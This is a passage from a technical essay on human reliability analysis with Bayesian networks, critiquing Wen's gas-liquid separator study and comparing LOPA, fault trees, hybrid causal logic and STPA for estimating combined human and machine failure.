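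Choosing the wrong database entry can greatly change the error probability. For dismissing critical data, the database gives a probability of 0.0016 if the crew has not already formed a wrong expectation and 0.25 if it has, which is about 156 times higher. Some entries are themselves expert judgements, including four of the six samples printed in the KRAIL paper, so choosing an entry does not always replace judgement with data.

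Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *TEAM-SimHRA*, used language models to play the control room crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated crew at Three Mile Island took 134.8 minutes to correct its diagnosis, close to the 138 minutes the real crew took. This match is partly a product of the design, because a moderator program gave the simulated operators hidden instructions whenever they recovered in a historically implausible way, and the simulation covered only about 150 minutes. Even so, the simulations passed only 43.5% and 52.6% of the checks for resemblance to the real accidents. Because both cases are accidents, they can't show how often such crews would have succeeded, a limitation they share with accident reports.

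Language models also make mistakes in the analysis that comes before the probability estimates. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, expert reviewers found that the models mixed up concepts from different methods, skipped required steps of the task analysis and identified human failure events poorly. In *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, Hildebrandt (2026) adds that a model may invent facts about a plant or assume that a procedure contains a step it has never seen. Hildebrandt proposes that the model link every rating to an approved source or mark it as unsupported, and that a human review each rating before it enters the calculation. In a credal network, an analyst could give an unsupported row a wide range of probabilities and see whether the missing evidence affects the decision.

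## What happened when the method was applied to a gas-liquid separator?

Wen's 2023 study modeled machine failures and human errors in one Bayesian network for a gas-liquid separator and compared its accident probability with that from a layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The network's probability was 76 to 1,100 times as high. But the two calculations started from different failure probabilities, so this difference does not measure the effect of dependence between machine failures and human errors. Several of the study's figures also fail basic checks.

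### The plant and its four layers

Wen took the plant from a case Thepmanee published in 2018. The separator runs at a lower pressure than the stream that feeds it. A pressure transmitter signals a controller, which adjusts the inlet control valve. If the valve stops responding, too much feed enters and the vessel may explode. A separate emergency shutdown system has its own pressure sensors, logic solver and shutdown valve. Both systems are conventional automation with fixed logic.

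Wen added two human layers to Thepmanee's case, which had left people out. The four layers, in order, are the control system, the operator's response to an alarm, the safety system, and a manual shutdown. Wen assumes that some deviation in pressure is always present, so each result is the probability of an accident given a deviation. The LOPA uses assumed typical failure probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, which multiply to one in ten million.

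### The inputs to the network

The network has ten inputs for machine failure. Wen took them from the OREDA offshore database and expert knowledge, and gave each a lower and an upper limit. The best case uses all the lower limits and the worst case all the upper ones.

| Machine failure | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| sensor | 0.105 | 0.215 |
| actuator | 0.105 | 0.215 |
| power supply | 0.0754 | 0.0754 |
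| control logic unit | 0.0473 | 0.0473 |
| network communication | 0.0269 | 0.0563 |
| input and output connections | 0.0269 | 0.0563 |
| model uncertainty | 0.0269 | 0.0563 |
| insufficient storage | 0.0269 | 0.0563 |
| system integration | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| random disturbance | 0.0000034 | 0.0000034 |

Four quite different faults have the same range, and so do the sensor and the actuator. This suggests that many of the values are general judgements, not measurements of particular equipment.

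On the human side, Wen chose 15 of the 20 performance influencing factors (PIFs) in the IDHEAS-DATA database and assigned each a range of human error probabilities (HEPs).

| Group | Factors, with the best-case and worst-case HEP |
|---|---|
| Environment | noise 0.021 to 0.028; heat 0.10 to 0.20 |
| System | transparency 0.030 to 0.15; interface 0.004 to 0.014; equipment and tools 0.052 to 0.072 |
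| Personnel | staffing 0.048 to 0.098; procedures 0.033 to 0.069; training 0.036 to 0.045; team and organisation 0.10 to 0.16; work processes 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Task | information availability 0.03 to 0.28; scenario familiarity 0.014 to 0.17; task complexity 0.0021 to 0.0156; mental fatigue 0.20 to 0.30; time pressure and stress 0.056 to 0.35 |

### The results, layer by layer

The network sorts each deviation into one of five outcomes, according to which layer stopped it.

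| Outcome | What happened | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | the control system worked | 0.970 | 0.963 |
| near miss | the control system failed and the operator stepped in | 0.0235 | 0.0317 |
| mishap | the operator failed too and the safety system worked | 0.0032 | 0.00394 |
| incident | the safety system failed too and the manual shutdown worked | 0.00286 | 0.00119 |
| accident | all four layers failed | 0.0000076 | 0.00011 |

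Wen does not list the failure probability of each layer, but it can be calculated from the probabilities of the five outcomes. The control system failed in every outcome except "safe", so its best-case failure probability is the sum of the other four, 0.0296. The operator failed in the last three outcomes, whose probabilities add up to 0.0061. Dividing 0.0061 by 0.0296 gives 0.21, the chance that the operator failed after the control system had failed. The remaining failure probabilities can be calculated the same way.

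| Layer, given that the earlier ones failed | LOPA | Network, best case | Network, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| control system fails | 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| operator fails | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| safety system fails | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| manual shutdown fails | 0.01 | 0.0027 | 0.085 |
| all four fail | 0.0000001 | 0.0000076 | 0.00011 |

Most of the best-case gap comes from the safety system, which fails 47 times as often as in the LOPA. The control system and the operator together widen the gap by a factor of six, while the manual shutdown, which is more reliable than in the LOPA, narrows it by a factor of nearly four. In the worst case, the safety system accounts for a factor of 25 and the manual shutdown for a factor of 8.5.

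### Why the gap does not measure dependence

A safety system could fail 47% of the time because it shares parts with the control system or because its own parts are very unreliable.

The inputs strongly support the second explanation. The LOPA gives the whole safety system a failure probability of 0.01, while the network gives a sensor alone at least 0.105. If any one of the ten faults were enough to disable the safety system, it would fail 37% of the time in the best case, even if it were independent of everything else. Dependence would then have to explain only the rise from 37% to 47%.

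However, the same ten inputs must also produce the control system's failure probability of 0.030, which is lower than the sensor's, so at most 28% of sensor failures can disable the control system. The conditional probability tables (CPTs) must contain strong assumptions about which faults matter to which system, but Wen printed only one table, for noise and heat. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 47% comes from shared parts.

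The machine inputs also have no stated time period. If 0.105 is the chance that a sensor fails at some point in a year, it is not the chance that the sensor is not working when the pressure rises. If a fault goes unnoticed until the next monthly test, that chance would be about 0.005, less than a twentieth of the figure in the network.

Wen's LOPA also assumes more protection than LOPA's rules allow. IEC 61511 does not allow a failure probability below 0.1 for an ordinary control system, and standard practice credits the operator only once. Following these rules gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001. This is almost the same as the network's worst case and 13 times its best case, so the network's results are not evidence that a properly conducted LOPA would have been too optimistic.

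### The baseline without people

Wen concludes that human participation does a great deal to compensate for machine failure. Wen bases this on a third calculation, in which the automatic systems work without people and have a 0.000815 probability of failing in a year. Both calculations that include people give lower probabilities.

The figure of 0.000815 depends on a table of component failures. One column is headed "Failure probability in one year" but contains exp(−λt), the probability that a part survives the year.

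| Part | Failures per million hours | Printed as the failure probability | Actual failure probability without repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| pressure transmitter | 500 | 0.0125 | 0.9875 |
| controller | 800 | 0.000905 | 0.9991 |
| control valve | 1,500 | 0.00000197 | 0.999998 |
| shutdown sensors | 346 | 0.0483 | 0.9517 |
| shutdown logic solver | 500 | 0.0125 | 0.9875 |
| shutdown valve | 1,340 | 0.00000798 | 0.999992 |

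The control valve has the highest failure rate but the lowest printed failure probability. This mistake carries through to the baseline of 0.000815, which is exactly the sum of the printed values for the three control parts multiplied by the sum for the three shutdown parts. With the correct column, both systems are almost certain to fail within the year, and the baseline is close to 1.

That result isn't believable either, because it would mean the control valve broke down about every four weeks. The rates may be failures per *billion* hours. The logic solver's rate of 500 would then be close to the processor's 482 per billion hours in Portinale and Bobbio's example. If faults stayed hidden until a yearly test, the control system would have an average failure probability of about 0.012 and the safety system 0.0096. Both are close to the 0.01 that Wen assumed in the LOPA. This reading is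 a guess, but it suggests the network's machine inputs are too high and the LOPA's are about right.

Without a valid baseline, the study has no evidence that people reduce the risk. The LOPA cannot provide that evidence because it assumes that people help. It multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, so adding any layer with a probability below 1 lowers the result.

### Results that move the wrong way

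Incidents fall from 0.00286 in the best case to 0.00119 in the worst case, even though every input is at least as high in the worst case, which should make the system less safe at every stage.

Incidents could fall without there being a mistake. An incident is a deviation that the manual shutdown caught, so if shutdowns fail more often, some incidents become accidents. But accidents rise by only 0.0001 while incidents fall by 0.0017, so this explains very little of the fall. The sum of the two probabilities is a better test, because it is the probability that the first three layers all fail. It drops from 0.0029 to 0.0013, and higher failure probabilities cannot cause that drop if a fault can never make a layer more reliable.

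A single misprint is unlikely, because the five outcomes add up to 1 within rounding in both columns. Either the tables changed between the two runs in some other way, or one table makes a layer work better when something has failed. In both cases, 0.0000076 and 0.00011 may not be the lowest and highest accident probabilities, so the range between them is no longer meaningful.

The failure probabilities of the two human layers also change in opposite directions. From the best case to the worst, the operator's falls from 0.21 to 0.14, while the manual shutdown's rises 32-fold. In the best case, the manual shutdown fails only once in 376 attempts, even though the operator and the safety system have both just failed. If the same crew handles both tasks, the manual shutdown's failure probability would be at least 0.05 even at THERP's low level of dependence. That would raise the best-case accident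 probability to 0.00014, which is 19 times the published value and higher than the published worst case.

### Noise, heat and certain error

The one printed CPT gives the probability of a human error caused by the working environment.

| Noise | Heat | Wen's table | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| no | yes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.12 |

An operator in a hot and noisy room would therefore always make an error. If noise and heat were each present 10% of the time, independently, they would coincide only 1% of the time. But nearly half of the errors caused by the environment would occur then, and the total of these errors would be 1.7 times the noisy-OR figure.

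The database Wen used does not support such a jump. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, found that noise makes people 1.1 to 1.5 times as likely to miss information and heat typically makes them about 1.4 times as likely. In IDHEAS, only information availability, scenario familiarity and task complexity set a base error probability. The other 17 factors, including 12 of Wen's 15, are weights that multiply it.

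In one experiment in the database, people doing mental arithmetic gave wrong answers 27% of the time in silence and 30% with traffic noise. An analyst who entered 0.30 as the error probability for noise would blame the noise for all the mistakes that people make even in silence.

IDHEAS adds up the increases from the different weights:

HEP = base HEP × (1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …)

With a base human error probability (HEP) of 0.01, a noise weight of 1.5 and a heat weight of 1.4, adding the increases from the two factors gives an HEP of 0.019. Multiplying the weights instead would give 0.021. Both are far below 1, which would mean certain error. Which rule is better is an open question. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with eight experts who had developed or studied such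 methods. They generally said that their methods' formulas, which often multiply the factors, followed historical convention. The few publications that compared the rules favoured adding.

The human inputs had also not been independently verified when Wen used them. Xing and colleagues warned of this in the draft and advised analysts to check the tables before using them. According to the NRC's *Research Information Letters*, the final database appeared in January 2025 and a verification report in July 2025, about two years after Wen's study.

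### What the study still establishes

Wen's network is useful mainly for its structure. It puts power supplies, communication links and system integration in the same graph as staffing, training and fatigue, whereas the LOPA reduces each layer to a single number. An engineer could use the list of 25 inputs as a starting point for another plant. Wen considers the probabilities too imprecise for anything except comparison, but the failed checks make the comparisons unreliable too.

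Near misses are the most common unsafe outcome, making up 79% of unsafe outcomes in the best case and 86% in the worst. Wen argues from this that plants should concentrate on the control system and the operator. However, the large share of near misses follows almost automatically from counting outcomes in order, since near misses will be the largest group whenever the operator catches most of the control system's failures.

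The choice of remedy depends on whether the plant wants fewer near misses or fewer accidents. By the network's numbers, the safety system is the weakest layer in both cases. Reducing its best-case failure probability from 0.47 to 0.01 would cut accidents 47-fold. Even a perfect operator response after a control system failure would prevent no more accidents than a perfect safety system, and the operator has less room to improve. These figures suggest that automation deserves more attention than human reliability, although Wen advises the opposite and may be right.

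Wen's written analysis also covers human-AI problems that the network leaves out. For example, a control system built to block human mistakes may treat a correct human action as a mistake, as happened with MCAS. In the study's tables, information availability is a separate input with a fixed range, and a sensor failure does not raise it. Yet in one IDHEAS-DATA experiment, error rates rose from nearly zero to 0.6 as the information people received became less consistent.

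### A fair rerun

A fair comparison would use the same inputs for both methods, as in the pressure vessel example. The LOPA would multiply together the layers' overall failure probabilities from the network.

The separator's two automatic systems have different sensors, logic and valves, so each part needs its own node. Only what the systems share should have arrows to both. The machine probabilities should all apply to the moment of a deviation, and the number of deviations a year should come from the plant's records.

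To estimate the probability of human failure, the analyst could follow the NRC's procedure in Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. Each factor would need two numbers, one for how often the condition occurs and one for its effect on errors. IDHEAS also includes the chance that time runs out, which matters for a manual shutdown because the earlier layers have used part of the available time. If the crew would make a mistake in 2% of shutdowns and has too little time in 10% of them, the failure probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.118.

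To illustrate the comparison, this example uses the automatic systems' failure probabilities of 0.012 and 0.0096 from the per-billion reading. The other numbers are invented. A shared power fault disables both automatic systems with probability 0.001. The crew is overloaded 10% of the time. When the crew is overloaded, the operator misses the alarm with probability 0.40 and the manual shutdown fails with probability 0.20. Otherwise, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01.

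| Layer | Failure probability by itself | Failure probability after the earlier layers failed |
|---|---|---|
| control system | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| operator | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| safety system | 0.011 | 0.086 |
| manual shutdown | 0.029 | 0.099 |
| all four, multiplied | 0.00000034 | 0.0000094 |

The network's figure is 28 times the product, entirely because of dependence. The shared power supply contributes a factor of eight and the crew's workload a factor of 3.4. If the plant gave the safety system its own power supply, with the same 0.001 chance of a fault, the accident probability would fall from 0.0000094 to 0.0000012, but the product in the left column would not change.

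An analyst should also publish every table so that others can repeat the calculation. The analyst should then raise each input in turn and check that the probability of several layers failing together never falls, a check that would have exposed the problem with Wen's incidents.

### What Wen did next

No corrected version of the study appears to exist. Wen's doctoral thesis, *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, came out in the same month, May 2023, and has no chapter on the network or the LOPA. The thesis also simulates a two-phase separator, but to study disagreements between the operator and the controller.

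*Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) defines a conflict as a difference between the person and the machine in what they observe, how they interpret it or what they do. For observations, it measures the distance d between the machine's reading and the person's. The severity of the conflict is e^d − 1, and the risk is the severity multiplied by the probability of a conflict, which also grows with d.

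This model covers cases that a network of failed layers can miss, such as the pilots and the autopilot at Nagoya working against each other. But it would miss the pressure vessel with one sensor. In Wen's equations, a sensor fault changes only the machine's reading, and the person still sees the true value unless they make a mistake or someone deceives them. If the operator's display shows the same frozen signal that the controller receives, the distance between their readings is zero, and so is the calculated risk. The severity also depends on the unit of measurement. A disagreement of 0.5 bar gives a severity of 0.65, but the same disagreement in kilopascals (50) gives more than 10²¹, so an analyst has to put the readings on a common scale first.

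*A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) returned to a two-phase separator and used a conflict model to compare ways of settling disagreements between humans and AI. Other researchers have not filled the gap that Wen's network was meant to fill. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026), a network analysis of the Ethiopian Airlines crash, still leaves that combination to future work.

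## How far can the numbers be trusted, and when is the network worth building?

The separator study failed checks that needed only its own published figures. A network can pass such checks and still be wrong, and accidents are usually too rare for accident records to show whether it is. The vessel's network predicts that the monitor and the operator both fail in 0.0109 of pressure rises, while multiplying their failure rates gives 0.0012. A plant with 20 pressure rises a year should therefore have about two double failures in ten years if the network is right, and probably none if the multiplied figure is right. Even if the network is right, though, the plant has an 11% chance of seeing none. For the four-layer example, with an accident probability of 0.0000094 per deviation, no plant would run long enough to test the prediction.

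Low error probabilities are also hard to test. If people do a task n times without an error, we can be 95% confident only that the error probability is below about 3/n. Showing that a human error probability is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 attempts without an error.

Analysts can still test parts of the network, and the most important part, the link between the monitor's misses and the operator's, is one of the easiest to test. The vessel's operator misses 6% of all pressure rises but 55% of those the monitor misses. If a trainer runs ten drills in which the alarm stays silent, with a dead sensor in half of them, the network predicts that the operator will miss five or six. If the true miss rate in these drills were 6%, five or more misses would happen about once in 6,600 sets of ten drills.

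### Predictions tested in reactor simulators

In 2014 the NRC published *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which compared predictions of human error with how crews performed. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 analyses of 15 human failure events. Fourteen licensed crews then worked through the same accident scenarios in a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. The teams used conventional methods such as THERP and SPAR-H, but many Bayesian networks take their probabilities from these methods.

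Each accident had a simple and a complicated version. In one accident, the reactor lost its normal cooling water, and the crew had to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. All ten crews whose results were usable managed this in the simple version. In the complicated version, two of the three water level readings were wrong, and seven of the ten crews started too late. The study rated the misleading readings as a main cause. This is direct evidence that instrument failure can make human error much more likely.

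The results also show how much we can learn from a few trials. The ranges below use the same kind of update as the section on experts, starting from half an imagined failure and half an imagined success.

| Crews that failed | Average estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 14 | 0.03 | 0.0001 to 0.13 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.0002 to 0.17 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.44 to 0.88 |

Data from ten crews are enough to reject a prediction of 0.1 for the hardest task, but for an easy task they are consistent with predictions of both 0.0005 and 0.1.

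Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each event, the teams' predictions differed by up to a factor of 100 in one type of accident and by a factor of ten or slightly more in the other. Many predictions were too low for the hardest events, partly because some teams assumed that crews following written procedures would not misunderstand the situation. No method consistently overestimated the risk, so an analyst can't rely on any one of them for a cautious estimate. The underestimates for events with failed instruments are the most worrying result for a network, because an analyst who uses these methods to fill the probability table rows where the sensor has failed is likely to get probabilities that are too low.

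The study also tested the usual treatment of dependence between errors. All seven crews that started the emergency cooling too late still started it before the reactor core was damaged. Most teams had used dependence formulas based on THERP, and their predictions were too pessimistic. At THERP's high level, where the second error has a probability of about 0.5, seven successes in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. At the moderate level, they would happen about a third of the time, so the data are evidence against only the higher levels. The NRC suggests that analysts consider the new information a crew receives after its first error, which a network can represent as a separate node.

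*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) examined whether such differences come from the methods or from the people who use them. Nine teams, at least two for each of four methods, predicted the performance of four American crews. Their predictions were closer together than those in the Halden study, possibly because some analysts had learned from it. But teams with similar numbers sometimes had different reasons for them. For example, they disagreed about how much of the error probability came from diagnosing the problem and how much from carrying out the response. They also drew different conclusions from interviews with trainers.

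These disagreements matter more for a network than for a single number because they can change which remedy a plant chooses. A better display will help if crews fail mainly at diagnosis, but simpler controls will help if they fail mainly at execution. A plant that asks two analysts to build the same network should therefore compare their arrows and preferred remedies as well as their accident probabilities.

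### Four networks tested on the same data

*A data-based comparison of BN-HRA models in assessing human error probability* (Abrishami, Khakzad and Hosseini, 2020) tested networks on data from people who evacuated a virtual offshore platform. Each of the 129 observations recorded the lighting, the type of training and whether hazards blocked some routes. It also recorded whether the person took too long to reach the lifeboats, spent too long backtracking, or was injured.

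The comparison covers four models. BN-SPARH and BN-CREAM fill their probability tables using fixed rules from SPAR-H and from CREAM, a method that estimates how much control people have over a situation. A third network learns its tables entirely from the data. BN-SLIM uses the formulas of the success likelihood index method, with weights and constants taken from the data. The distance in the last column is the square root of the summed squared errors, so lower is better.

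| Model | Slow evacuation | Long backtracking | Injury | Distance from observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| observed | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | |
| learned from data | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.065 |
| BN-SLIM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.157 |
| BN-SPARH | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.430 |
| BN-CREAM | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.790 |

The two rule-based networks gave all three tasks the same error probability because the working conditions were the same. Guessing 0.5 for every task would give a distance of 0.42, slightly better than BN-SPARH's.

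This comparison favours the learned network because it was tested on the same data it was fitted to. Abrishami and colleagues therefore used four-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into quarters, fitted the models to three of them, tested on the fourth, and repeated this until each quarter had been the test set. The learned network had the smallest error on the fitting data but did considerably worse on the test data, which suggests it had fitted chance patterns. On the fitting data, BN-SLIM's distance was 0.13, compared with 0.34 for BN-SPARH and 0.74 for BN-CREAM. BN-SLIM's distance changed little on the test data, so they judged it the best of the four.

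The test provides little evidence about rare errors, since people failed in 17% to 74% of attempts. Nobody was injured under the best conditions, so the researchers assumed an injury probability of 0.000001 there. At most 66 people had the better training, and 66 attempts without an injury would show only that the probability is below about 5%. The assumed value also affects other rows. For someone with the less effective training, in good light and with clear routes, BN-SLIM's formula gives an injury probability of 0.00024, but it would give 0.056 if the researchers had assumed 0.01 for the best conditions.

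The researchers also showed how much an irrelevant factor can matter. When they added "available time" to BN-SLIM and made its good and bad states equally likely, the distance rose from 0.157 to 0.373. BN-SPARH always includes eight factors and BN-CREAM always includes nine, but the experiment had data on only three. The researchers had to adapt all the methods to the data, and they warn against applying the results to the original versions.

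Such tests are uncommon. Mkrtchyan and colleagues reviewed 26 studies published between 2006 and 2013, mostly from nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation. According to a summary by Podofillini and colleagues, analysts typically filled some tables from data and the rest from judgement, rather than combining the two in one table. Analysts also mostly asked experts for probabilities one by one, which can make the reasons for their answers hard to trace, and nobody had systematically compared the formulas that reduce this work. Mkrtchyan and colleagues later made such a comparison, but in 2025 Xiao and colleagues still listed scarce data and reliance on expert judgement as limitations.

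### Extreme inputs and sensitivity

An analyst can find mistakes in a network without any data by choosing inputs for which the answer is obvious. If the vessel's operator always misses a pressure rise when the alarm is silent, the probability of a double failure must equal the monitor's failure rate, 0.0198. If the operator misses 5% of pressure rises whatever the equipment does, the probability must equal 0.0198 × 0.05.

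Extreme inputs can also reveal a poor formula. When Podofillini and colleagues compared their network for errors of commission with earlier analyses of 26 real events, the earlier estimates fell within the network's 90% ranges. But the network underestimated the influence of conditions that barely encouraged an error and overestimated that of conditions that strongly encouraged one.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the result. The table halves the vessel's inputs one at a time.

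| Input | Original value | Both fail, after halving it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensor misses the rise | 0.01 | 0.0069 | −36% |
| monitor silent, sensor failed | 0.99 | 0.0069 | −36% |
| operator misses, sensor failed and monitor silent | 0.80 | 0.0069 | −36% |
| monitor silent, sensor works | 0.01 | 0.0094 | −14% |
| operator misses, sensor works and monitor silent | 0.30 | 0.0094 | −14% |
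| operator misses, sensor works and monitor alerts | 0.05 | 0.0109 | none |
| operator misses, sensor failed and monitor alerts | 0.50 | 0.0109 | none |

The operator's error rates after an alert don't affect the probability of a double failure, because a double failure happens only when the monitor gives no alert. That probability usually depends most on the shared causes and on how likely the human is to fail after the machine has failed.

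Halving every input treats them all as equally uncertain, which they are not. If the sensor's failure rate could be three times higher or lower, the probability of a double failure could be anywhere from 0.0056 to 0.027. The operator's 0.80 might be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, but that changes the result only from 0.0089 to 0.0119, because a probability that is already high cannot rise much. The plant should first improve its records of sensor failures to get a more reliable estimate. It can reduce the risk by making the sensor more reliable or the operator less dependent on it.

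### Objections to the method

One common criticism is that a network only returns its experts' assumptions as numbers. Røed, Mosleh and colleagues (2009) largely accept this in *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method*. They argue that the probabilities express uncertainty and have no true values to check against, so the people affected need to trust the process that produced them. This concedes too much, because drills can measure the operator's miss rate after a silent alarm. The assumptions also have consequences that the experts may not have foreseen. An expert can fill in the vessel's tables without noticing that a separate pressure reading would cut the risk by nearly half and better electronics by only a quarter. If the result seems wrong, the expert can find the row responsible and dispute it.

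The graph also omits failures that nobody thought of, as does every method that starts from a list. The usual remedy is to add a small probability for "other causes", but this works only if those causes can affect several safeguards at once. Suppose an unlisted cause, such as a flood or a cyberattack, has a 0.001 probability of disabling every safeguard. For the vessel, this raises the probability of a double failure by about 9%. For the four-layer example in the separator section, it raises the accident probability from 0.0000094 to about 0.001, more than 100 times as high. The more failure probabilities an analyst multiplies together, the more the result depends on there being no unlisted shared cause.

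Learned systems pose a different problem because an update can make earlier measurements out of date. With the network, the plant needs to remeasure only the learned component and the operator's response to it, but it does have to remeasure both. Take the invented leak-detection camera from earlier, which misses 30% of leaks in steam and 1% otherwise. Suppose operators have learned to check carefully in steam, where they miss 10% of the leaks the camera misses, but miss 60% elsewhere. An update reduces the camera's miss rate in steam to 1% but raises it to 20% at dusk. Steam and dusk each account for 2% of leaks.

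| | Before the update | Just after the update |
|---|---|---|
| camera misses the leak | 1.58% | 1.38% |
| camera and operator both miss it | 0.65% | 0.82% |

The camera and its operators now perform worse together, even though the camera itself has improved, because the operators don't yet know where the new version fails. An analyst who updated only the camera's overall miss rate would have predicted that their joint performance would improve.

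A more fundamental objection is that accidents can happen when nothing has broken. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from this idea. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive, and looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that are missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon. In the 1994 accident at Nagoya, the pilots and the autopilot were both working but gave opposing commands. An analyst who builds a network by listing broken parts would miss this conflict.

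A network can represent such a conflict only after someone has identified it. STPA identifies unsafe actions but does not estimate how often they happen. Bao and colleagues combine the two approaches for digital protection systems in nuclear plants. They use STPA to find software failures, including ones that could disable several redundant parts at once, and add these to a fault tree of the hardware. BAHAMAS then estimates the software's failure probability.

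Røed and colleagues acknowledge a related criticism from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who argues that some accidents come from the behaviour of a system as a whole and cannot be described as a chain of events. A dynamic network can include feedback between people and machines, but only the interactions its builder chose to model.

### Using live plant data

A precise result can also hide weak inputs, even when the network uses current plant data. *Accounting for Safety Barriers Degradation in the Risk Assessment* (DiMaio, Scapinello and colleagues, 2021) builds a network for a slug catcher, a vessel that receives oil and gas from offshore platforms and begins to separate the gas from the liquid. The network contains six safeguards against a leak, including the control system, the pressure protection system and the safety management system. Each safeguard's health is high, medium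 or low, and each level has its own failure probability. The network updates the probabilities of the three levels once a year from the plant's records.

For the control system, the analyst takes a year of pressure readings and estimates how close their extremes came to the safe limits. The result is an indicator between 0 (at the limit) and 1 (at the normal pressure). In the example the indicator is 0.771, which the model converts into a 0.55 chance of high health, 0.44 of medium and 0.01 of low. The failure probabilities for these levels are 0.0024, 0.0182 and 1, so the control system's overall failure probability is

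0.55 × 0.0024 + 0.44 × 0.0182 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.019

More than half of this comes from the 0.01 chance of low health, a judgement built into the conversion that stays the same even if the indicator is perfect. The model cannot give a failure probability below 0.014, however good the readings are.

In an illustrative update, the indicator drops to 0.518, meaning that pressure at its extremes was about halfway between normal and a limit. Under the model's rules, this raises the control system's failure probability to about 0.25, 13 times its previous value. The probability of a flash fire rises only about fourfold, from 0.0000009 to 0.000004, because the pressure protection system improved in the same year.

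The calculation also multiplies the six safeguards' failure probabilities as if they were independent. The safety management system's indicator is close to its worst possible value, but the calculation leaves the other safeguards' failure probabilities unchanged. If poor management raised the failure probability of task management, another of the six, from 0.05 to 0.5, a leak would be more than nine times as likely, which is a larger effect than the whole year's update.

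DiMaio and colleagues asked 11 experts about the safeguards that had no data. The experts' estimates of how many leaks a year would happen without any safeguards ranged from 0.14 to 100,000 (about one every five minutes). For a safeguard called operating integrity, one expert expected far fewer leaks when its health was medium (0.01 a year) than when it was high (5,000 a year). The model averages the experts' answers, weighted by job, experience and education, into a failure probability of 0.311 for high health, which doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Seed questions, which have known answers, might have shown who had misunderstood the task.

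The model's structure is useful because a plant can update the model each year without rebuilding it. The same approach could work for an AI assistant if the plant recorded how often the assistant was wrong and how often operators noticed. The network would also need arrows for the causes its safeguards share.

### Choosing a method

The six main options differ in how much work they need and which questions they can answer.

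| Method | What it needs | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| layer of protection analysis (LOPA) | the frequency of each initiating event and one failure probability per layer | the layers share no equipment, people or information |
| LOPA with a dependence correction | also the chance that a later layer fails after an earlier one has | there is one known dependence and the plant only needs today's risk |
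| fault tree with common cause terms | a list of parts, their failure rates and beta factors | the layers share hardware, and people play a small part |
| hybrid causal logic | fault trees, a network of human and organisational factors, and software that solves them together | the plant has good fault trees, and the same working conditions affect several tasks |
| full Bayesian network | a probability table for every node, with experts and drills to fill them | people and machines rely on each other, and the plant wants to compare remedies or update its estimates |
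| STPA | a description of the controllers, their commands and their feedback | the question is what could go wrong, not how often |

Hybrid causal logic keeps event trees for the accident sequence and fault trees for the hardware, and connects a Bayesian network to the events that depend on people. Røed and colleagues apply it to leaks from pipe joints that offshore workers have refitted after an inspection. The technician's own check, a check by someone else, and a leak test can each catch a badly fitted joint. Time pressure and the technician's experience each affect several of the events that can defeat these safeguards, so each is a single node with several arrows. The plant can then change the states of the nodes to compare, for example, a longer shutdown with a tight schedule worked by experienced staff.

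The fault trees and the network have to be solved together. Suppose two checks each fail with probability 0.3 under time pressure and 0.02 otherwise, and there is time pressure 20% of the time. Each check then fails 7.6% of the time. An analyst who enters 0.076 for each check in a fault tree gets 0.0058 for the probability that both fail, but the true probability is 0.018. Røed and colleagues also warn that the method takes a lot of work and that their shortcut for filling in the network's tables simplifies the relationships between factors.

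For the vessel, the choice depends on how much risk the plant will accept. Crediting only the monitor gives a cautious estimate of 0.0198. If the plant can accept that, it needs no further analysis. If it can accept only 0.015, one good estimate of the operator's miss rate after a silent alarm is enough, because it lowers the figure to 0.0109. If it can accept only 0.005, it has to make changes, and a full network is worth building to compare the remedies. In this case, neither adding a separate pressure reading nor ending the operator's reliance on the alarm is enough alone, but doing both is.

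STPA is a useful first step when the automation is new or includes a learned component, since its findings can become nodes in whichever model follows. A full network is not worth building if nobody will measure how people perform when the machine has failed, because its most influential human inputs would be guesses. A simple LOPA that gives no credit to the operator would be cheaper and safer.
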